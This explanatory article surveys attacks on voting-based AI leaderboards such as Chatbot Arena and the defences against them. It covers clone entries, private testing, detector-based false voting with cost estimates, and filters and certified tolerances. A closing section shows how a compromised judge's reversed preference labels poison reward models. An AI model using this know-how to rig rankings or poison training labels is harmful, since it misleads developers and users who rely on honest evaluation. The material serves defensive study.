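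The gain can be large when models are evenly matched. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them instead enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

Hays and colleagues also ran simulations based on Arena's rankings of 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths, generated honest votes at random, and added one to five clones of each model in turn. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Part of that may be luck, since each simulation drew new votes, which could have changed a model's rank even without a clone. Gains were larger on the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, where each pair had 30 votes or fewer, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. Close scores are common. The top model had only a 58% chance of beating the 20th,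 a gap of about 56 points.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted identical copies of a model to the live Chatbot Arena site, and one ranked several places above the other. Arena, then called LMArena, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. In the example it discussed, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,054. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points, so this 15-point gap isn't a sign of a fault in the scoring. But a company with several entries exploits this kind of sampling error, so the reply doesn't answer the concern about clones.

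### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly argued that testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena inflated the scores of the companies that did it most. A company could enter several versions under code names, see how they scored, and release only the best. Arena first answered that it published a score only for the version a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the bias comes from choosing which version to release.

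In its fuller reply, Arena estimated that a company that tests 50 versions and collects 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It dismissed the paper's figure of more than 100 points as the output of a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

A rough calculation supports Arena's number. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the typical error in a score is about 6.3 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions will score about 14 points above its true strength, or 2.25 times that error, and ties would reduce this somewhat. For the best of 50 versions to gain 100 points, their scores would need a typical spread of 44 points, which is seven times the sampling error and too much for luck to produce. The versions would have to differ in how much voters like them. The company would then be picking a version that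 voters do prefer, which Arena calls a legitimate use of testing.

Eleven points is still a lot near the top of the ranking, where models may be only 2 points apart. At the time, Arena counted votes from the testing period towards the published score. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to label the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release. If 3,000 test votes produce an 11-point bias, 2,000 unbiased votes reduce it only to about 6.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 30,000. Hays and colleagues mention a cleaner solution, which is to leave the test votes out of the public score.

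The two sides also disagreed about who had access to testing. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere, the Canadian AI company that led the research, test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Neither side was neutral, since Cohere competes with the companies that the paper described as favoured and Arena was defending its own product.

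Singh and colleagues also complained that some companies' models appeared in far more battles than others. The Decoder reported peak sampling rates above 34% for both Google and OpenAI. The researchers calculated that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, and that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give users better answers, and promised to mark retired models clearly. It rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, which means much of this disagreement was about what counts as open.

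Extra battles make a Bradley–Terry score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. The more serious concern is that a company whose models appear more often collects more prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues reported that training on Chatbot Arena data improved a model's results by 112% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. Arena objected that the experiment didn't show what would happen with human voters on the live site. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how large the advantage would be there.

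In the clearest known case of a misleading rank, Meta entered a different version of its model from the one it released, and neither false votes nor luck was involved. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it entered a version tuned for chat, which wrote long answers full of emojis and reached second place. The public couldn't download that version, and the one Meta did release ranked 32nd, as Goedecke recounts. Voters may have sincerely preferred the chattier answers.

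## Can operators keep false votes out?

A false vote looks just like an honest one, so an arena's operator can't detect it by checking each vote as it arrives. The operator can make false votes more expensive to cast, or look for suspicious patterns and delete votes afterwards. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues) acknowledges that neither approach will stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could hire many people to vote. It therefore concentrates on raising the cost of an attack.

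### What an attack costs

Their formula adds up three expenses:

total cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of a detector

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many actions the site allows per account, where an action is either requesting a battle or casting a vote. If an attack takes 10,000 actions and the site allows 500 per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts.

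On a site without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The only real expense is the detector that recognises the target model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker would collect 50 answers to each prompt from each of 30 models, which would cost up to $2.20 per prompt, or up to $440 for their 200 prompts. Chatbot Arena already had bot checks, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users when the study appeared in January 2025.

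If the site requires a new prompt for every battle, the attacker needs a new detector each time, at $2.20 each. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first place took 206,000 interactions, so the detectors would cost about $453,000, roughly a thousand times the cost of attacking an unprotected site.

Other attackers might pay far less. Cho and Kim's InterPol and the classifier of Min and colleagues could recognise models on prompts they had not seen in training, which would avoid most of the cost per prompt. A company promoting its own model could look up the answers in its own records. The rule also has to cover battles that don't end in a vote. Claude's rise took only 3,127 votes, so applying the rule only to those would add about $6,900.

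### Raising the price

The table shows which part of the formula each control raises. The 100-battle limit and the price of solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) are illustrative assumptions.

| Control | What it raises | Effect on an attack with 206,000 battles | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | Price per account | Depends on the price of an account | Less anonymity |
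| Rate limit | Number of accounts | 2,060 accounts at 100 battles each | Frequent voters have to stop |
| CAPTCHA | Price per action | $412 at $2 per thousand | A puzzle for each battle |
| Unique prompts | Price per action | $453,000 at $2.20 per prompt | Votes on common questions don't count |

Logins and rate limits work best together. A rate limit forces the attacker to open more accounts, which makes the attack more expensive only if accounts cost money. Without a limit, one account is enough. With a limit of 100 battles per account and a price of $1 each, the attack costs an extra $2,060. A site without logins can limit each internet address instead. Min and colleagues thought a daily limit per address could largely stop target-only voting, because gaining a single place may take more than 10,000 battles.

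Most people already have an email address or phone number they can log in with, so making an account takes them little effort. However, Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. That could change their prompts as well as their votes.

The same researchers suggest basing the rate limit on honest users' activity, for example by setting it at the median. This would be very strict, because up to half of honest users do more than the median. In the researchers' data, users cast an average of 3.5 votes each. A limit of four battles per account would force the attacker to open 51,500 accounts, but it would also turn away enthusiasts, who probably supply a large share of the votes.

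A daily limit mainly slows the attacker down. At 100 battles a day, one account would need more than five and a half years to complete the attack, and 100 accounts three weeks. Honest votes would keep arriving in the meantime and dilute the false ones.

Requiring a CAPTCHA for every battle isn't worth the burden on honest voters. Commercial services solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, and at the price assumed here, an attacker would spend less on them for the whole attack than on training the detector. If each puzzle took an honest voter ten seconds, the 1.67 million votes in the record would have required about 4,600 hours of puzzle-solving.

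Requiring unique prompts would hurt honest users because people often ask the same things. An arena can avoid this problem by supplying the prompts itself. TTS Arena, which compares text-to-speech systems, counts only votes on prompts from its own pool, according to its *Ranking*. This also stops voters from choosing prompts that suit a favourite model. But the pool must be too large for anyone to prepare for, and the votes no longer show how models handle the questions people actually ask.

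### Looking for unusual voters

Other defences look at the votes themselves. Huang, Nasr and colleagues start from the assumption that honest users have broadly similar preferences, so an attacker's votes should stand out. Their test has four steps:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user would be to cast each of this user's votes.
2. Multiply these probabilities together to get L, the likelihood of the whole sequence, and calculate T = −2 ln L. The more surprising the votes, the higher T is.
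3. Simulate many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes, and calculate T for each of them.
4. Treat the user as suspicious if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high.

As a simplified example, suppose a user votes in 20 battles, and in each one an ordinary user would choose the stronger model 75% of the time. An ordinary user would pick the weaker model about five times, which gives a T of 22.5. Someone who picks it 12 times has a T of 37.9. Fewer than one ordinary user in 1,000 would score that high, so the test flags this user.

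The test is weak when a user has cast only a few votes. In this example, a user who cast three votes, all for the weaker model, would not be flagged, because 1.6% of ordinary users would do the same by chance. The average user in the record cast hardly more than three votes, so the test mainly affects heavy voters.

The test also flags some honest users. At its 1% threshold, it can flag up to one ordinary user in 100 by chance. In a record of 477,322 users, that could be nearly 4,800 people if all of them had voted often enough to be tested. Other honest users may vote unusually because they have unusual needs, such as writing in a language that a low-ranked model handles especially well. Deleting their votes would make users seem to agree more than they do.

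In simulations, the test identified attackers who voted for the target and chose random winners in all other battles. Min and colleagues found that the test also detected the version of omnipresent voting that uses past votes. In both studies, detection weakened when an attacker's votes resembled ordinary ones.

### Publishing slightly altered scores

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose adding random errors to the published scores and keeping the true ones private, to make honest voters harder to imitate. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so the errors shouldn't affect their choices. Someone who uses the leaderboard to decide how to vote will tend to reproduce its errors.

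The operator can then divide the probability of a user's votes under the altered scores by their probability under the true scores. A high ratio suggests that the user is following the leaderboard. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attackers at the same rate of false alarms, provided that both sets of probabilities are correct.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the published table puts one of them 100 points ahead. Honest voters choose that model half the time, while someone who votes at the rate the table predicts chooses it 64% of the time. Each vote for it multiplies the likelihood ratio, which compares the second kind of voter with the first, by 1.28. Each vote for the other model multiplies the ratio by 0.72. If the votes come from someone following the table, the ratio would reach 100 to 1 after about 116 votes on average. If the table were off by only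 20 points, it would take about 2,800.

The researchers found that larger errors made attackers easier to detect but the leaderboard less accurate. They measured the lost accuracy by how far the errors moved models from their true ranks.

Even modest errors would be damaging at the top of a leaderboard. If two models are 2 points apart and the operator adds a random error of typically 10 points to each score, the published order will be wrong 44% of the time. Yet by the calculation above, with errors of this size the operator would need more than 5,000 votes from the same user to expose an attacker. People who bet on the leaderboard would also win or lose money because of the operator's deliberate errors.

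The idea also conflicts with openness. According to Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, anyone can audit the ranking with the code and data Arena has released. If Arena released enough votes for a proper audit, anyone could also recalculate the true scores.

### Suspending users and discarding votes

Min and colleagues tested two simpler rules. The first is meant to catch target-only attackers who always abstain or always vote "tie" when the target is absent. Since the target rarely appears, these attackers often give the same response many times in a row. If a user repeats a response for a set number of consecutive battles, the site discards their next 200 votes. Even when the rule allowed 100 identical responses in a row, it removed about 80% of the rise in rank from target-only voting with abstentions.

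Many honest people also use arenas without voting. Arena reports more than 700 million conversations but only about 82 million votes. Many of those conversations were in modes without voting, so the figures overstate how often people abstain in battles. Still, a rule that counts abstentions could discard the votes of an honest user who usually reads the answers and leaves.

The second rule filters individual votes instead of users, because an attacker may have several accounts. It discards a vote if the losing model was a strong favourite. The table shows the average gain in places after 20,000 battles in the main simulation, when the attacker uses the abstaining version of target-only voting.

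| Discard a vote if the loser's predicted win rate was above | Target-only | Omnipresent, with past votes | Omnipresent, with published scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even with the strictest filter, the omnipresent attackers gained six places or more. The filter would do almost nothing among the leading models. A predicted win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of 147 points, but only about 56 points separated first place from 20th on Arena's text leaderboard in January 2026. The filter would have kept every vote between two of those 20 models, including false ones.

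The strictest filter would also delete many honest votes. Suppose a model wins 75 of 100 honest battles against a weaker one, as their scores predict. The filter would delete all 25 losses and leave 75 wins, so the gap between the two scores would grow. A good model that started with an undeservedly low score would have trouble recovering, because the filter would discard its wins over much higher-rated models.

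### What Arena does now

Arena's leaderboard policy has no section on vote security, though an older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did. That section listed Sybil attacks, in which one person operates many accounts, as a particular concern and included plans for statistical checks and optional logins. Arena has since introduced both, but it describes its defences in several places.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) prohibits false, misleading, excessive or bad-faith votes, as well as paying or accepting money for votes. It also bans automated access and allows each person only one account. The terms don't define "excessive", and the site's FAQ invites people to vote as often as they like. These rules give Arena grounds to remove an attacker once it has identified them.

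Arena (2026) requires an account for its image and video arenas and for the modes in which users choose the models. People can register with Google or a verified email address, but not a temporary one. In April 2026, anonymous text battles were not on the list of features that needed an account, so visitors could apparently vote on the text leaderboard without logging in. Logged-in users get higher rate limits, which encourages people to register but also lets each account do more.

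Arena (2026) says that its limits on each model and on chats overall are partly meant to prevent automated use, and that users who reach a limit must wait because they can't pay to get around it. The help page doesn't give the numbers. In June, Arena (2026) added a daily usage limit for everyone. By August, Arena (2026) was testing a daily balance of credits that battles in the text and code arenas don't use up. Users can therefore keep voting in those arenas after their credits run out, whether their votes are honest or false.

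Arena filters the results after people vote. According to its Leaderboard Changelog, it keeps only a limited number of conversations for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. This is much milder than a ban on reuse. It makes heavy reuse of a small set of prompts less effective, but it doesn't make every battle cost $2.20. In January 2026, Arena extended duplicate removal to its text-to-image and video arenas and began applying its other filters more consistently. The rankings changed only slightly.

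Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The changelog doesn't describe the test or give the number of votes removed. Publishing the exact threshold would help attackers, but without any figures, outsiders can't tell how many false votes the filter catches or how many honest users it excludes.

Two changes in 2026 affected who can vote. In the video arena, members of a Discord community could previously vote on answers to one another's prompts. Since March, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. In May, Arena began counting votes from the battles it inserts into 10% of direct, one-model chats. These votes come from logged-in users because direct chat requires an account. Users can't request these battles.

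## Can a different counting rule resist false votes?

Filters remove suspicious votes before the operator calculates the ranking. The operator could instead keep every vote and change the calculation so that a group of false votes has less effect.

The standard Bradley–Terry fit limits the effect of each vote but not of a group. One added vote gives its winner at most one surplus win, however surprising the result. A second identical vote has nearly the same effect as the first, and as Fleisig and colleagues point out, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of repeated votes. If A has beaten B 60 times and lost 40, 1,000 false votes for B put B ahead by 496 points, and 10,000 put it ahead by 889. Scores also have no upper limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that some sets of results have no finite best fit. If a model has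 won every battle, for example, raising its score always makes the record more probable. A small penalty on extreme scores keeps them finite, but it doesn't stop a group from changing the ranking.

Statistical rules that ignore extreme values, such as the median, don't help against false votes, because a false vote for B is identical to an honest one. With only two models, any rule that treats all votes alike has to follow the majority, so 21 false votes for B are enough to overturn A's lead of 60 votes to 40. To do better, a counting rule needs more information, such as who voted, what the prompt was, or which company made the model.

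### Giving strong models' wins more weight

Fleisig and colleagues borrowed their main proposal from elections. Under the Borda count, which Bradley–Terry resembles, a voter can do great damage to a rival by ranking it last. With 55 candidates, moving a rival from second place to last takes away 53 points, almost as much as the 54 points for first place. The harmonic version of the count gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The rival then loses about 0.48 points from the same move, less than half the value of first place. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found the same tactics in both countries, with much less effect in Nauru.

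Arena voters don't rank all the models, so the method needs a substitute for the ballot. It first ranks the models by their head-to-head results. A model in place r then gets the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

and each of its wins counts w times in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. With β = 0, every win counts equally. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully, a win by the second counts 0.625, and a win by the 55th counts 0.26.

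Fleisig and colleagues tested this against strategic nomination, which means adding ten copies of a model that the target does well against. The last column gives their measure of agreement between the old and new rankings as a number of model pairs, out of 1,485.

| β | Largest gain in places | Average gain | Pairs that change order without any attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
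| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

They preferred β = 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly. An operator might reasonably choose β = 0.5 instead, since it lowered both the largest and the average gain and changed the honest ranking half as much.

They left the effect on false votes for later work, and there are reasons to doubt it would be large. In the two-model example, the attacker's extra vote gets the same weight as each of B's 40 honest wins, so it still moves the gap by ln(41/40). With more models, the weights change how much each pair contributes, and only a simulation could show the net effect.

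The weighting also exaggerates leads. If honest results fit the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying each model's wins by w adds ln w to its score. With β = 0.75, the gap between first and second place therefore grows by ln(1/0.625), or 82 points. Two equally good models in those places would end up 82 points apart, and the preliminary ranking would determine which came first. A few false votes could swap them in that ranking, and the gap would make the result look decisive.

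A counting rule can make cheating harder and still leave it worthwhile. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares four ways of combining results from many test datasets into one ranking. For almost every model, mean win rate was at least as hard to manipulate as each of the other three rules. Under all four, however, models with higher scores tended to need fewer changes. Mean win rate is a form of the Borda count, so a rule that is easy to manipulate in elections can be comparatively hard to manipulate elsewhere.

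### Balancing the prompts

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, to counter people who flood an arena with prompts that suit one model. Ten thousand extra battles in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian results more precise without giving Hungarian more weight.

The paper doesn't test equal weights for each group, and they would create a new weak point. Its dataset has about 100,000 battles in roughly 40 languages. If each language counted equally, a vote in a language with only 20 battles would count as much as 125 average votes, and an attacker would need only 20 false votes to make up half of that language's results. The operator could require a minimum number of votes per group, but then speakers of rare languages would have less influence on the ranking. The groups also have to match the attacker's choice of prompts, so balancing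 languages wouldn't stop an attacker who casts many false votes on maths questions.

Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version without fixed groups. It measures how similar each prompt and answer is to every other one in the record. Each battle then uses the sum of the strengths of all the models behind similar prompts and answers, instead of a model's own strength. Repeating a battle adds to the sums on both sides, so each copy should matter less than the one before. A model would have to win many different kinds of battle to move far in the ranking. The proposal is only theoretical so far, and computing all the similarities could take a lot of computing power.

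### Asking companies to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues designed a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to counter companies that enter copies of the same model. Each company submits a ranking of its own models, and the operator fits the scores as usual. The operator then lowers scores where needed so that no model finishes ahead of one that its company ranked higher.

The rule works because the company has to pick a winner in advance. In the live test by Singh and colleagues, two copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,054. The company would have kept the 1,069 if it had listed the higher-scoring copy first, but both copies would have received 1,054 if it had listed the other first. The first-listed copy is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so on average the company does no better than with a single entry. Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining benefit shrinks towards zero as the number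 of models and the number of votes per pair grow.

In simulations based on Arena's scores, copies brought almost no gain on average, though a few models rose by up to about two places. When companies ranked their own models correctly, the final ranking was also more accurate, often with dozens more pairs of models in the correct order. It was usually more accurate even when the companies made mistakes.

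Companies don't always have a reason to rank their own models truthfully. A company that hopes to lead the table of open models might list its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open one's score. Hays and colleagues offer a variant that removes this motive by making the correction separately within each leaderboard. Another variant ignores the company's ranking when the votes clearly contradict it. Neither variant deals with a company that enters copies of a model one at a time and keeps listing the newest first until one gets a lucky score.

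All of this assumes honest voters. With false votes, the rule could help an attacker. Suppose a company ranks X above Y, and they have 1,500 and 1,498 points. A rival who pushes X down to 1,480 also pulls Y down to 1,480 without voting against Y. The variant that overrides the company's ranking limits the damage, but only once the confidence intervals of X and Y no longer overlap.

### Estimating how reliable each voter is

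The standard fit gives every vote the same weight, regardless of who cast it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena data don't identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. An operator that can link votes to accounts could estimate each voter's reliability together with the models' scores and give less weight to voters who keep contradicting everyone else.

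*am-ELO* (2025) does this. It was tested on a public set of 33,000 arena conversations. Keeping only people with at least 50 votes left 42 voters, with about 103 votes each, and 20 models. When the experimenters corrupted some voters' choices in four ways, the ranking stayed stable and the method identified the abnormal voters.

This method is promising for a small group of regular judges, but the average arena user casts far too few votes for it to work. It also requires honest voters to outnumber dishonest ones among the people it can assess. Like vote filters, it can penalise honest people with unusual taste.

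### Certifying how many false votes a lead can survive

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, leave the scores unchanged and also publish a claim for each pair of models: "A leads B, unless more than k of the votes on the pair were corrupted." They call k the claim's corruption tolerance. The operator chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and the chance that any of these claims about the pair is ever false stays below that rate.

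The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees every published tolerance and can cast any number of false votes, even all in one burst at the best moment. Earlier methods assumed a limit on the rate of corruption at each step, which rules out bursts. Khosravi and Huo give one tolerance for votes that an attacker adds, as an outsider with fake accounts might, and a lower one for votes that an attacker sees and then reverses, as a dishonest labeller might.

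The tolerance calculation uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on A in every battle with B. With a moderate bet, the money grows by 10% when A wins, shrinks by 10% when A loses, and stays the same after a tie. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that A is better, if all the votes are honest.

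An added false vote can multiply the money by 1.1 at most. To allow for b false votes, the operator divides the money by 1.1 b times and checks whether 20 units are left. If A wins 600 of 1,000 battles, the gambler ends up with

1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.4 million units

which can be divided by 1.1 another 126 times before it falls below 20. The lead tolerates 126 added votes. A reversed vote turns a 10% loss into a 10% gain, which multiplies the money by 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. On this stricter count the lead tolerates only 60. Khosravi and Huo prove that a smaller charge per vote would not be safe at every error rate.

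A gambler who makes smaller bets can withstand more false votes in the long run but takes longer to reach a conclusion. The full method therefore runs 14 gamblers with different bet sizes, reduces each gambler's money according to its bet size, and averages the reduced amounts.

The method described here certifies only that A has had an advantage over B at some point. That is the same as A being better if the models and voters don't change, but if they do, the certificate can remain for a while after A has lost its advantage. A second version, with a slightly different betting formula, certifies that A leads on average over all the votes so far. Its tolerances on real votes were slightly lower.

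### What the guarantee costs in votes

The table shows the average number of direct battles needed in simulations without ties or attacks.

| A's true win rate (lead in points) | To certify the lead at all | To tolerate 100 added votes | To tolerate 100 reversed votes | To tolerate 400 added votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% (14) | 4,866 | 9,908 | 13,930 | 20,936 |
| 55% (35) | 807 | 2,462 | 3,879 | 6,327 |
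| 60% (70) | 208 | 944 | 1,609 | 2,739 |

Protecting a large lead takes relatively few battles, but protecting a small one takes impractically many, and a better method wouldn't help much. Khosravi and Huo derive a lower limit on the number of battles needed by any method with the same guarantee. For a 2-point lead without ties, the limit is about 181,000 direct battles on average before the lead can tolerate a single false vote. An arena that drew evenly from 300 models would need roughly 8 billion battles to produce that many between one pair.

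They also applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Llama 3 70B's lead over the smaller Llama 3 8B, based on 14,858 battles, could withstand 2,056 added or 1,009 reversed votes. Claude 3 Opus's lead over a version of GPT-4, based on 7,190 battles, could withstand only 11 added votes. The method could not certify an order for three of the 20 pairs with the most battles.

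GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 5,868 times in the last 120 days of the data. When this pair was tested alone, GPT-4o's advantage tolerated 53 added or 26 reversed votes. When Khosravi and Huo tested all pairs together, they could not certify the advantage. The 129 models form 16,512 ordered pairs, and keeping the chance of any error among them at 5% takes roughly 16,512 times as much evidence per pair, so the gambler needs about 330,000 units instead of 20. This stricter requirement lowered the tolerance of GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4 Turbo from 345 added votes to 225, a drop of 120, which is more than the 53 added votes that its advantage over Claude could tolerate when tested alone.

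The joint test certified 613 orderings among about 1,960 pairs that had met in those 120 days. An operator could certify more by naming a short list of important pairs in advance, but choosing the pairs after seeing the votes would void the guarantee.

The same logic applies to private testing. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes the best, its certificate has to allow for the greater chance that one did well by luck, which takes about 35 more votes with the moderate bet above. In simulations where no version was better than its opponent, the method wrongly certified the best of the 27 in 52% of runs without this correction and 2.5% with it.

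Ordinary confidence intervals did much worse under attack. Khosravi and Huo replayed the votes on three close pairs of models and simulated attacks that promoted the slightly weaker model in each pair. They recalculated a standard 95% interval after every 50 votes. Without an attack, the interval wrongly showed the weaker model ahead at some point in 7% of replays. A burst of 100 false votes raised that to 40%, and 400 raised it to 100%. The certificate for added votes was wrong in about 1% of replays. It failed completely when the attacker reversed votes instead of adding them, but the stricter certificate still worked.

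An attacker can still remove a true certificate. Removing the one for Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B took 1,986 added losses, about equal to its tolerance. The tolerance is also measured in votes, not people, so it offers little protection if one person can easily create many accounts.

I think the bigger limitation is that the certificate uses only direct battles, whereas the leaderboard also uses results against all the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's simulated rise from fifth place to first took 3,127 false votes, or about 24 per opponent. GPT-4o's single-pair certificate could have remained valid despite those votes, so it might still have favoured GPT-4o while the leaderboard put Claude first, which would at least be a useful warning.

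### Reporting near-ties as ties

A much simpler option is to give the same rank to models that the votes can't separate. Arena publishes a rank spread, but according to Hays and colleagues, it did not allow ties in the ranks themselves as of March 2026. They note that sorting models into groups of equals would change the incentives to cheat.

Showing closely rated models as tied makes small attacks useless. A model with 10,000 battles against equal opponents whose scores stay fixed needs about 58 extra wins to gain 2 points, which can move it up several places on an ordinary leaderboard. If the leaderboard shows models within 50 points of each other as tied, the same model, starting level with its rivals, needs about 1,670 extra wins before its displayed rank changes. None of the other rules has shown an effect this large against false votes, and this one doesn't require voter identities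 or cooperation from companies.

*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the 50-point band as a rule of thumb for "practically tied". The band is too wide for a leading arena, because in January 2026 it would have tied nearly the whole top 20 of Arena's text leaderboard and hidden some real gaps between those models.

Ties based on confidence intervals are narrower where there are more votes, but an attacker can still target the boundary of any tie. Under the 50-point rule, a model 48 points ahead of a rival needs only 2 more points to break the tie, so ties mostly protect models in the middle of a group.

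The operator could combine the two ideas and rank one model above another only when that order is certified against a stated number of false votes. Khosravi and Huo tried something close to this on five benchmarks, where the risk is that a developer trained on the test questions. They calculated each model's best possible rank as Arena does, but used certificates instead of confidence intervals. The method could not separate the top two models on any of the benchmarks, and on two of them any of the top six could have been first.

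That would be an honest leaderboard, but people who want a single winner would not like it. The Polymarket contract described earlier paid out on the highest score, so even if the leaderboard had shown two models as tied, a bettor would still have had a reason to push one of them ahead by a point.

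## How does a compromised judge distort a reward model?

Reward models learn from preference labels through the same Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into a leaderboard. A compromised judge, a human or AI labeller whose labels serve someone else's aim, can therefore distort a reward model the way a false voter distorts a leaderboard. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train another model, so a slight bias in the labels can cause a large change in that model's behaviour.

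### From a score per model to a score per answer

In place of a leaderboard's score θᵢ for each model, a reward model computes a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Developers often build one from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer z is then

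P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of this loss over all labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

As on a leaderboard, fitting chooses scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and only differences between scores matter. But adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so a reward model has a free constant for each prompt, while a leaderboard has one for the whole table. A compromised judge can therefore favour some answers to a prompt over others, but can't make them all look good.

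### What a reversed label does

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, so it predicts that A wins with probability p = 0.88. If the judge prefers A, the loss is 0.13. The loss's gradient, which determines the direction and size of the training update, has magnitude 1 − p, or 0.12, and training widens the gap between the scores. If the judge reverses the label, the loss is 2.13, the gradient has magnitude p, or 0.88, and training narrows the gap. The reversed label's gradient is more than seven times as large as the honest label's.

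As with a vote on a leaderboard, reversing a label changes the total push by 1, whatever the value of p.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on preference labels. The best-known method is *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), whose gradient has the same weighting. Labels that contradict the model's current ranking of a pair get the most weight, so this method is also sensitive to reversed labels.

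### How a label affects answers nobody compared

In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and answer, and η is the list of weights that training learns. For LLaMA 7B, each list has 4,096 entries. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, so training is a logistic regression on those differences. A leaderboard is the special case in which the only features are the models' names.

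The influence formula for leaderboards therefore carries over. One added label changes the weights by about

Δη = (1 − p) H⁻¹(φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected))

where H now describes how firmly the existing labels fix each weight. The new weights apply to every answer. On a leaderboard, a vote reaches other models through shared opponents, while in a reward model a label reaches other answers through shared features.

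Suppose 1,000 labels compare answers that differ only in whether their tone is enthusiastic, and the labels split evenly. One more label for enthusiasm raises the reward model's weight on enthusiasm by 0.5/250, or 0.002. One more vote would widen the gap between two equally rated models with 1,000 battles by the same amount. The extra label also raises the score of enthusiastic answers about tax law, even if all the labels were about recipes.

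When a judge favours answers with a particular trait, each label also trains the reward model to favour whatever else sets the preferred answer apart, such as its length or accuracy. Over many labels, these other differences tend to cancel out unless they usually accompany the trait. A judge who always favours the same trait therefore has a clearer effect on the reward model than one who reverses labels at random.

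In practice, training changes the features as well as the weights. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated the influence of single labels on a reward model with about 42 million trainable parameters. The full H would have had about 42 million rows and columns, so they used an approximation and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

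The researchers measured whether each label made the reward model better or worse at predicting a small set of trusted labels. The method flagged 100 labels in an unaltered public dataset, and human annotators judged 47 of them wrong. But the trusted set has to target the suspected bias. To look for labellers who favoured long answers, the researchers collected 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular bias wouldn't know which pairs to collect.

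### Where the comparison with leaderboards breaks down

| | Leaderboard | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What gets a score | Each AI model | Each answer, based on its text |
| What the attacker must recognise | Which model wrote an answer | Which answer has the favoured trait |
| Who judges | Usually any visitor | People or AI models that the developer chooses |
| Judgements per pair | Often many on the same two models | Usually one on the same two answers |
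| Possible aim | A higher or lower rank for one model | A style, opinion, brand or topic |
| How to undo the damage | Delete the false votes and refit | Retrain the reward model and any model trained on its scores |

Hiding the models' names doesn't help here, because the compromised judge can read both answers and doesn't care who wrote them.

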